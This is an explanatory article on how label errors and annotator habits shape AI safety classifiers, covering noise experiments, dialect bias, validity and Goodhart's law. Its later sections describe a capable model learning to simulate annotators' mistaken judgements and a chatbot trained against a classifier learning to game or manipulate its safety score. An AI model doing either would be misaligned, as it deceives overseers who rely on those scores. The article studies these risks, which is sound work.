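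Early stopping and regularisation do not remove consistent mistakes, such as labelling every polite refusal "unsafe", because the network learns simple rules early whether or not they are correct. Stopping early can also prevent the classifier from learning the hardest correctly labelled examples. Cordeiro and Carneiro note that these examples can look just like wrong labels during training. A threat without violent words, for example, may take longer to learn than an obvious one.

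### Random flips in fine-tuned language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* fine-tuned three older language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, after flipping a share of the training labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
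| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Typing and grammar mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point, while wrong labels lowered it far more.

An ideal classifier would lose nothing at any of these noise rates, because the flips were random and affected fewer than half of the labels. The losses must therefore come from limited data and from how the models trained, possibly including memorisation. Qwen2 did little better than guessing when 40% of the labels were flipped.

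The comparison between models is less reliable, because results seem to vary a lot from run to run. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering task, where wrong answers replaced correct ones, its score fell to 52 at 30% noise but only to 74 at 40%. Noise also hurt Qwen2 more than GPT-2. Kim and colleagues' finding would suggest the opposite, since Qwen2 was trained with a form of LoRA and GPT-2 with full fine-tuning, but the two models differ in other ways too.

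### The LeanGuard experiment

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a similar test on LeanGuard, a safety classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once and outputs a verdict without generating text. Na trained it on 127,465 examples with a share of the labels flipped at random, then measured its average F1 on public benchmarks. Na repeated the test on a smaller model, T5.

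| Labels flipped | LeanGuard F1 | T5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.55. The LeanGuard figures come from one training run per noise level. LeanGuard's scores on the original labels varied by about 0.26 points between runs, so the overall decline is clear, but its exact slope is uncertain.

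Na concludes that the encoder is robust to "realistic label noise", but the flips were symmetric and F1 depends only on which verdict scores higher. In the ideal case, that comparison is the only decision rule that symmetric noise leaves intact. The training set was also large, and each example was used only once, which left the model little opportunity to memorise. One would expect a small drop in F1 under these conditions.

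Many deployed guardrails use a stricter cut-off to avoid blocking harmless requests. Na found that LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful items when it may wrongly flag only 1% of safe ones, but he did not repeat this measurement for the models trained on flipped labels. He also argues that guardrails that write out their reasoning before the verdict are no more robust. The noise experiment can't settle that, because he did not train such a guardrail on flipped labels.

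Label errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, and 100 of the harmful ones are requests disguised as fiction. Annotators miss 60 of those 100 and label everything else correctly, so only 3% of all labels are wrong. If the classifier recognises the disguise as a type of text, its ideal score for such prompts is 0.40, the share that annotators labelled harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 corrects errors when they are a minority for every type of prompt, but here most labels for the disguised requests are wrong, so the classifier misses all 100 and its F1 falls from 100 to 94.7. If the same 3% of labels had been wrong at random, the ideal classifier would have lost nothing, and LeanGuard's slope implies a loss of about a quarter of a point.

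### Tests with less random mistakes

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared random and patterned label errors. Its model is built on ModernBERT-large, the same encoder as LeanGuard, but handles office decisions such as which department should answer a customer's message. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri corrupted some of the training labels and tested the model on 1,065 examples with their original labels.

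In one version, the researchers replaced a label with a random wrong answer. In the other, patterned version, they always used the wrong answer that models trained on the original labels were most likely to give, so a question about logging in might be labelled as a question about passwords. With 20% of labels corrupted, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the random version and 7.4 points in the patterned one, each measured in a single run. A simpler classifier based on word and character counts, trained three times on each set of labels, also lost more accuracy with patterned errors. With 40% of labels corrupted, it lost 19.5 points in the random version and 35.1 in the patterned one.

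The result applies to safety labels only by analogy. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so patterned noise can't favor one wrong answer over another and has to concentrate on one class or one kind of text. The patterned noise also differed from the random noise in that its errors were both consistent and tempting, and the experiment can't show which property caused the damage.

The scores changed as the formulas predict. On the original labels, the model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% random errors, accuracy hardly changed, but average confidence dropped by about 11 points. With 40% random errors, average confidence was 24.3 points below accuracy. Part of the drop may come from a final step that adjusts the model's confidence, because that step also used corrupted labels. A developer who checked only accuracy at 10% noise would miss the drop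 in confidence, which could make a system that acts on scores above 0.9 behave quite differently.

Tests with real annotation errors are harder to run because somebody has to establish the intended labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues in which BERT withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse under realistic noise that depended on the text. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a study in which 20% class-dependent noise lowered accuracy by up to about 20%. Neither result is specific to safety classifiers.

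The relabelling studies of WildGuardMix and BeaverTails described earlier are the closest evidence for safety data. Training on the new labels improved the classifiers only slightly, but both studies measured the gains on held-out data that may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. To test whether the pattern of errors matters apart from their number, a developer could train the same guardrail on the same prompts with three sets of labels: ordinary annotators' labels, labels from a careful second review, and the reviewed labels with as many flipped at random as the review had corrected. If the guardrail trained on the annotators' labels did worse than the one trained on the randomly flipped labels, when tested on prompts with reviewed labels, the difference would come from which prompts the annotators mislabelled.

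## How a classifier comes to copy particular annotators

Annotators' random mistakes on similar texts have no pattern, so a classifier trained on enough labels learns little more than their average. But a classifier can learn an annotator's stable habits, because they are predictable from the text. If an annotator marks every sarcastic remark unsafe, for example, training rewards the classifier for predicting that label in the same way as it rewards detecting harm.

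### A strict annotator and a lenient one

Suppose two annotators label a site's comments, with one label per comment. They agree about threats and about small talk, but not about borderline insults such as "What a pathetic take". The strict annotator calls this insult unsafe 80% of the time and the lenient one 20%. The site has also divided the work by topic, so that the strict annotator labels 90% of the political posts and the lenient one 90% of the gaming posts. The shares of these insults that end up with the label "unsafe" are:

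- political posts: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- gaming posts: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Cross-entropy training fits the recorded labels, so a classifier that can tell the topics apart learns to output 74% for an insult in one topic and 26% for the same insult in the other. The 48-point gap is the product of two differences, (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2). It would be zero if the site had assigned posts at random or the annotators had shared a standard.

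If each topic has the same number of insults, a classifier that ignores the topic would output 0.5 for every insult, with an average loss of 0.69. Using the topic would lower the loss to 0.57, and knowing which annotator labelled each post would lower it to 0.50, so the topic gives the classifier more than half of the benefit of knowing the annotator. If the work is divided among annotators in the same way, collecting more labels only makes the pattern easier to learn.

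A cut-off at 0.5 then exaggerates the difference. The site removes the insult from every political thread but no gaming threads, although even the strict annotator allowed one in five.

Testing the classifier on randomly held-out posts won't reveal the problem. Its verdicts match 74% of the labels on these insults, while a classifier that treated both topics alike would match 50%, so the test favours the classifier that copied the annotators. If the test labels came from new annotators who flag half of these insults in either topic, both classifiers would score 50%.

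*Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes a long-tailed pattern in paid crowd work, in which very few annotators contribute most of the labels. But if items are assigned at random, one annotator must supply a large share of the labels to change the classifier's decisions. Suppose an annotator supplies a share s of all labels and marks some expression unsafe 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. The classifier's score for that expression is 0.2 + 0.6s. This is 0.26 if the annotator supplies a tenth of the labels, and it passes 0.5 only if the annotator supplies more than half. If the work is divided by topic, one person can supply more than half of the labels for a topic without labeling half of the dataset.

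### When the annotators wrote the text

The best-known experiments on this problem are in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). They used three datasets in which crowd workers wrote the questions or sentences as well as the answers. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice questions, each based on a science fact, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it, or did neither.

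The researchers first trained BERT with and without the writer's ID number attached to each example. They then trained it on some writers' examples, tested it on other writers' examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. The last column of the table shows the difference in accuracy for five sets of five writers who had each contributed few examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Change on unseen writers, in points |
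|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The writer's ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The model could also often identify the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognize examples by each of the five most productive writers in a dataset and to put all other examples in a sixth class. Its F1 for these five writers was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI. For one OpenBookQA worker who wrote 24% of the questions, its F1 was 0.8.

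The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA is the most quoted result, but it comes from a small test. That set of writers had contributed about 44 questions, 0.8% of the dataset, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was nearly 8 points. However, the drop was at least 12 points for all five sets of writers, so the effect is fairly well supported for this dataset.

The model might also have done worse on unseen writers because their questions were harder. To check, the researchers moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples by each of the five most productive writers, one writer at a time, from the test set to the training set. If difficulty were the only cause, a few more examples should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on these writers rose quickly by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with how they wrote. On MNLI, accuracy barely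 changed, perhaps because that dataset is far larger and depends less on a few people.

### What carries over to people who only label

People who write questions leave traces of their style in the text, but people who only label comments don't, so a classifier can't recognise a labeller from the wording. It can still infer who probably labelled a text if the developer assigned work by topic, language, source or date. The OpenBookQA result is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a comment classifier would lose on new annotators, but a better one for safety datasets in which the same workers write attacks on a chatbot and then judge the replies.

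People who only label have habits that a model can learn. Orlikowski and colleagues predicted an annotator's labels better when they used that person's ID number. Liu and colleagues also found stable differences between groups. In their Wikipedia data, women marked 16.4% of comments as toxic and men 12.1%, while annotators over 30 marked 15.1% and younger ones 12.5%. Women and annotators over 30 also marked more comments as personal attacks and more as aggressive.

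They also estimated each annotator's sensitivity and specificity and tested whether these varied by group. Both measures differed significantly by age on all three tasks, but neither differed significantly by education. Because the researchers used majority votes in place of intended labels, an annotator who was right when the majority was wrong would appear inaccurate. This hardly matters for copying, because the classifier fits the recorded labels whether or not they are correct.

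A habit that everyone in the pool shares is present in all the labels, so neither random assignment nor a majority vote removes it.

### Dialect in hate-speech labels

African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, has inoffensive uses for some words that outsiders may read as rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect consider harmless. At the time, Perspective API gave this sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

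The researchers examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the paper calls White-aligned English. For "abusive" in the second collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

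These false positives are errors even by the annotators' own labels, so the classifiers went beyond copying the annotators. The choice of tweets probably contributed. The first collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a lexicon of hate speech, and annotators labelled 77% of the tweets offensive. If the search brought in many tweets in African American English because they contained such terms, a classifier would learn to treat the dialect as a sign of offensive language even if the annotators understood it. The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the annotators' habits and how much from the sampling.

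The errors spread to other data. On a large set of tweets whose dialect other researchers had estimated, both classifiers were about twice as likely to give their "offensive" or "abusive" label to tweets in African American English. On tweets from users who had stated their own race, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. These gaps show bias only if neither group's tweets are more toxic on average, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) also linked the dialect to higher offensiveness scores.

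Sap and colleagues got better evidence about the annotators by having three separate groups of workers judge the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers said that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Asking workers to consider race also made them less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally.

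So the classifiers had learned, in part, how people judge these tweets when they don't consider who is speaking. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Stereotypes in labels and classifiers

Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked whether labels also depend on what annotators think of the group under attack. In their first study, 857 US adults rated eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for warmth and competence. They then labelled 56 disputed posts about those groups from the social network Gab. Participants applied 3% more hate-speech labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.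 The effect is small, but it directly links annotators' opinions to their own labels.

The pattern reversed in an existing dataset of 27,665 Gab posts, where 18 trained research assistants had labelled about 5,100 posts each. The researchers had no record of these annotators' opinions, so they measured stereotypes by how close a group's name lay to words for warmth and competence in a model of word meanings trained on Wikipedia. Posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent were less likely to be labelled hate speech by a majority of their annotators. Most of the assistants were young, educated and liberal, and this or their training may have made them more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, Gab users may attack those groups more often.

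Finally, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on this dataset, each on 100 random splits. All three made more false positives on posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The results for missed hate speech were less consistent. Their 2021 preprint, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, used only BERT and reported more misses for the same groups. The published version added another language model, RoBERTa, which missed less hate speech in posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as incompetent.

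The last study doesn't establish that the classifiers learned the stereotypes from the annotators. BERT and RoBERTa were already pretrained on large amounts of human writing that contains the same stereotypes, and any classifier may learn to associate a group's name with hate if most training posts that mention it are hateful. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on labels from annotators with a high opinion of a group and another copy on labels from annotators with a low opinion of it. If the two classifiers then treated new posts about that group differently, only the labels could explain the difference.

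### Learning the rule that combined the labels

A classifier copies the rule used to combine annotators' labels as well as the annotators' judgments. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* re-examines GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged using 28 emotion categories. A tag entered the final dataset if at least two annotators had chosen it. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and only "approval" received two votes, so it became the comment's label even though three of the five had not chosen it.

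A BERT model trained on the final labels had an F1 of 0.46. When Kucharski scored the individual annotators against the same labels, 87% of them did worse than the model. The model had learned from thousands of examples which tags the rule would keep, while the annotators were reporting the emotions they saw, so its higher score doesn't mean that it recognised emotions better than they did.

### The human-simulator argument

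A model may therefore predict labels well but do less well at the task they stand for. In their work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, Christiano and colleagues raised a more serious version of this worry, about models that have information their annotators lack. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the feared outcome the "human simulator", in which the model learns to output what a human would say instead of its own best prediction.

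Suppose a chatbot's cleaning advice would produce a poisonous gas, and the answer doesn't mention it. Most annotators don't know the chemistry, so 80% of them label such answers safe. The model does know it. A classifier could use that knowledge in two ways:

- It could report the danger, with an output of 0.95. Its average loss on these answers is then −0.2 log 0.95 − 0.8 log 0.05, or about 2.41.
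- It could predict the annotators, with an output of 0.20, which gives a loss of 0.50.

Predicting the correct label and predicting the annotators' label give the same output on texts that annotators judge correctly. Predicting the annotators therefore fits the labels better overall, especially where their errors are most predictable. A weak model can't exploit this because it can't tell dangerous answers from harmless ones. A more capable model can, so on this argument greater capability could lead a classifier to copy the annotators more exactly.

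Cleaner labels would reduce a classifier's incentive to copy its annotators, but it might still learn to do so. If the annotators made no mistakes on the training texts, copying them and judging the texts correctly would both fit the labels perfectly. The two strategies would give different answers later, on texts too difficult for the annotators to judge.

By this argument, simulating the annotators gives the lowest loss, but training may not find that strategy. The model has to learn where annotators go wrong as well as what is harmful, from a limited number of examples. A pretrained model may already represent harm clearly, in which case training only has to connect that representation to the output. This is the hope behind the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

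### Students that partly outgrow their supervisors

No one can yet observe people supervising a model that knows far more than they do across the board, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

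(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family. Results depended strongly on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

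Students copied some of their supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they share errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must make the same error on at least 10% of all examples. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels.

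But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to do so. This counts against the simple prediction that more capable models imitate their supervisors more exactly.

Human mistakes may be easier for a large model to copy than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that large models learn a great deal about human behaviour from their training text, but have little reason to have learned how a small model errs. Their initial experiments also suggested that students did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, and an annotator's habit of marking all swearing unsafe is very easy to imitate. Their weakest results came from the task closest to safety labelling, which also concerns people's judgements of chatbot replies. Even the ceiling for that task came from human comparisons, so a student that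 recovered the whole gap could still have been copying human habits.

Changing the training objective can make a student copy its supervisor less. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. This raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. In a safety classifier, a term like this may also make the model confidently wrong about a dialect that some of its annotators understand.

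Later theory is broadly consistent with these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's error and finds that the student is limited mainly by the quality of its supervisor and by the training objective. It also advises against training for too long, because the student then overfits the weak labels. For tasks that predict a number or a distribution, it proves under certain assumptions that the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree, which guarantees no gain for a student that never disagrees.

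### How to detect copying

Most tests for copying need a record of who labelled each item. Demartini and colleagues recommend keeping this record together with the annotators' background attributes.

With a record of who labeled each example, a developer can train a model to predict the annotator from the text alone. If examples were assigned at random, the model can't do better than always guessing the annotator who labeled the most. In the example with the strict and lenient annotators, the topic alone identifies the right person 90% of the time. The developer can then add annotator IDs to a model that predicts the labels, as Geva and colleagues did. If this improves the predictions, the annotators have different labeling habits. Uneven assignment is harmless if annotators label alike, and if their habits differ but assignment is random, the classifier learns the pool's average. The strict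 and lenient annotators caused trouble because they had different habits and mostly labeled different topics.

Developers can measure the effect on the classifier with an annotator-disjoint split, in which they train on labels from some annotators and test on other annotators' labels for new texts. Geva and colleagues recommend such splits but had to allow for differences in difficulty, because each writer had produced different questions. Developers of safety classifiers can avoid this problem by having both groups of annotators label the same test texts. If the classifier matches the training annotators' labels better than the other group's, and annotators within each group agree with one another equally well, the classifier has probably learned something specific to the training annotators.

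A disjoint split of annotators will miss any habit that both sets share. For example, randomly splitting the crowd workers in the dialect study would put people who misread African American English on both sides. Detecting a shared habit requires new annotators who differ in the relevant way, such as speakers of the dialect, or the same kind of workers given more context. New annotators are also the only option when one language model labelled nearly all the data, as GPT-4 did for WildGuardMix's training set, because there are no other annotators to hold out.

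Fresh labels will also differ from the old ones for ordinary reasons. In the study by Sap and colleagues, ratings from workers who saw only the text had a correlation of 0.59 with the original labels in one collection and 0.33 in the other, partly because the workers and the original annotators answered different questions. The informative cases are new texts, which the classifier never trained on, where a careful second review overturns the original annotator's label. If the original mistakes were random, the classifier can't predict them, and its predictions should usually match the review. If its predictions keep matching the original labels instead, the classifier has learned the annotator's habitual mistakes.

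## What happens when a flawed label is optimised

A classifier that copies its annotators can do well on held-out labels and still be bad at detecting harm. Psychologists and political scientists have a similar problem when they measure intelligence or ideology, and have developed ways to check whether they are measuring what they intended. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these checks to machine learning.

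### Labels as measurements

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from something they can observe, such as income, by assuming how the two are related. For a safety classifier, the construct is whatever the developers mean by harm, and the recorded label is the measurement.

Jacobs and Wallach begin with the example of measuring height, where each reading is the true height plus an error. If a ruler's errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and men overstate it more, so averaging thousands of profiles doesn't remove the error. Labels contain both random errors, such as misclicks, and systematic ones, such as when no annotator recognises a coded slur.

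A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a measurement with a high retest score can still be incorrect.

Validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table shows how each aspect applies to a toxicity score.

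| Aspect of validity | What a developer would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible, with insults above greetings? |
| Content | Does the score cover everything the policy means by toxicity, including veiled threats, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of toxicity that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant | Does it also track something it shouldn't, such as the writer's dialect? |
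| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it, such as whether readers leave the thread? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe, for instance that heated election threads are more toxic than recipe threads? |
| Consequential | What happens to users when a site acts on the scores? |

Developers mostly test how well a classifier predicts held-out labels, which usually have the same flaws as the training labels. The classifiers that flagged harmless tweets in African American English lacked discriminant validity, and testing them on the original labels could not have shown how much of the problem came from those labels.

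Agreement with another classifier can also mislead, because both may rely on the same flawed label. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in US courts that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this would be little evidence that any of them predict crime. Two guardrails trained on GPT-4's labels could similarly agree because they learned from the same source. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

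### The health-cost label

A well-known case of a label that measured the wrong thing comes from US healthcare. Some programmes give extra support to patients with complex health problems, and health systems use risk models to choose whom to enrol. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most, but need is hard to measure, so many of the models predict how much a patient's care will cost instead.

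Jacobs and Wallach describe Obermeyer and colleagues' (2019) analysis of one such model. The cost of a patient's care depends on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Black patients made up only 18% of those the model identified for enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with similar predicted costs.

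Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Suppose spending is proportional to need, but one group receives 70% as much as another at every level of need. Even if a model predicts costs perfectly, a patient from the first group must have about 43% more need (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) to get the same predicted cost. Testing the model on held-out costs would not reveal this problem. The researchers found it by comparing the model's predictions with a separate measure of health.

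A site that trains its classifier on user reports takes a similar risk. An insult that most of a forum's members agree with may draw no reports, so the classifier learns that such insults are acceptable there.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The health model went wrong without anyone manipulating the cost records. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, which begins when somebody optimises the measurement. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

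Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the examples below, a developer uses a classifier's safety score to choose a chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot.

- In the regressional form, the score is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. The reply with the highest safety score out of 1,000 is probably safe, but less safe than its score suggests.
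- In the extremal form, the score tracks the goal on ordinary texts but not on extreme ones. Replies with a word of caution may be safer than replies without one, so the classifier learns to reward caution. A reply with forty warnings then scores higher still, though it is no safer.
- In the causal form, the score responds to something that accompanies safety but doesn't produce it. Careful writers add disclaimers, so disclaimers predict safe replies. Adding "for educational purposes only" to instructions for making poison raises the score without removing the danger.
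- In the adversarial form, somebody games the score on purpose. A commenter whose threats the site keeps blocking switches to a code word that the annotators never saw.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional form has a simple formula. Let G be a reply's true safety and M = G + ξ its score, where ξ is an error independent of G. Assume that G and ξ are normally distributed, measure both from their means, and choose units in which M has a variance of 1. If 60% of the score's variance comes from G, then G has a variance of 0.6 and ξ has a variance of 0.4.

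Now consider the quantity R = G − 0.6M. Its covariance with M is

Cov(G, M) − 0.6 Var(M) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

Because R and M are both built from the same two independent normal variables, zero covariance makes them independent. R therefore averages zero whatever the score is, which gives

E[G | M = m] = 0.6m

If a reply scores 3 standard deviations above the mean, its expected position on the goal is 1.8 above the mean, measured in standard deviations of the score. The other 1.2 is, on average, luck. Because the goal varies less than the score, 1.8 is about 2.3 of the goal's own standard deviations. The chance that the reply is really as safe as its score indicates is less than 1%.

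*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version and points out that, under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected goal value. Selecting for high scores gives the developer less than the scores indicate, but it never lowers the expected goal value.

*Embedded Agency* considers this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to shrink each score. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which reply ranks first. Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the error comes entirely from annotators, and one reply has a score of 3 from a single annotator while another has an average of 2.5 from ten. Averaging ten independent ratings cuts the error variance from 0.4 to 0.04, so about 94% of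 the variance in the averages reflects the goal. The second reply's expected value on the goal is about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the first.

### Four kinds of pressure

Ordinary training alone can produce some of the disappointing results that developers may blame on Goodhart's law. It helps to separate fitting the labels, choosing among models, people changing what they write, and training a generator against the classifier.

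When a classifier fits flawed labels, the flaws are enough to explain a poor result, because even an ideal classifier learns only what its labels contain. The same applies to the health model, which would have underestimated Black patients' needs even if nobody had used it to select anyone. Overfitting is an exception, as when a network memorises wrong labels. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy.

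When test scores contain random error, the model with the best score tends to do worse on a fresh test, because picking the top score favours models whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose a developer tests 20 classifiers, each with a long-run accuracy of 90%, on 1,000 items. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, but will average only 90% on a fresh test. Classifiers tested on the same items tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gap is usually smaller. A fresh test won't reveal a bias that the old and new labels share.

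People who change their behaviour to pass a classifier are in effect searching for its errors themselves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites a model by Hennessy and Goodhart in which a regulator makes predictions about people who can alter their data to get a better decision. The classifier's errors may not appear in ordinary traffic. A classifier can label every comment in last month's sample correctly and fail next month because users have found a spelling that it misclassifies.

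A developer can also train a chatbot to produce replies that the classifier scores highly. Each update makes high-scoring replies more likely, and after thousands of updates the chatbot may write texts unlike any the annotators labelled. All the non-adversarial forms of Goodhart's law can then occur together. The adversarial form could also occur if the chatbot were capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately.

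A developer needs careful labels from before and after the optimisation to tell whether it made the classifier's score less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts, or the score was poor to begin with. Suppose reviewers find that 4% of the replies the classifier passes are unsafe. If the figure is still 4% after the developer trains the chatbot against the classifier, the score is flawed, but there is no sign that optimisation made it less reliable. If the figure rises to 15%, the chatbot has learned to produce unsafe replies that the classifier wrongly passes.

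### When more optimisation does harm

When errors are normally distributed, stricter selection gives diminishing returns but does no harm. It can do harm when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are safe, and the classifier ranks almost all of them correctly. But one reply in 1,000 contains odd phrasing that earns it a top score whether or not it is safe. If the developer keeps the top 10% of replies, one in 100 of those will have the odd phrasing, and half of these will be unsafe, so 99.5% of the kept replies are safe. If the developer keeps only the top 0.1%, all of them have the odd phrasing and only half are safe, the same share as with no selection.

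El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out the general pattern. As above, the measure is M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G. They study how the correlation between M and G among the items with the highest M changes as selection gets stricter. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is useless, while in the strong form it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

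| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal levels off, and the correlation becomes zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
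| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation becomes negative |

When errors follow a power law, the chance of an error exceeding a large value falls only as a power of that value, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible. A bad reply needs a larger error than a good one to pass the cut-off, and errors that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by a wider margin. Among the selected replies, the bad ones therefore score higher on average, which makes the correlation between score and quality negative.

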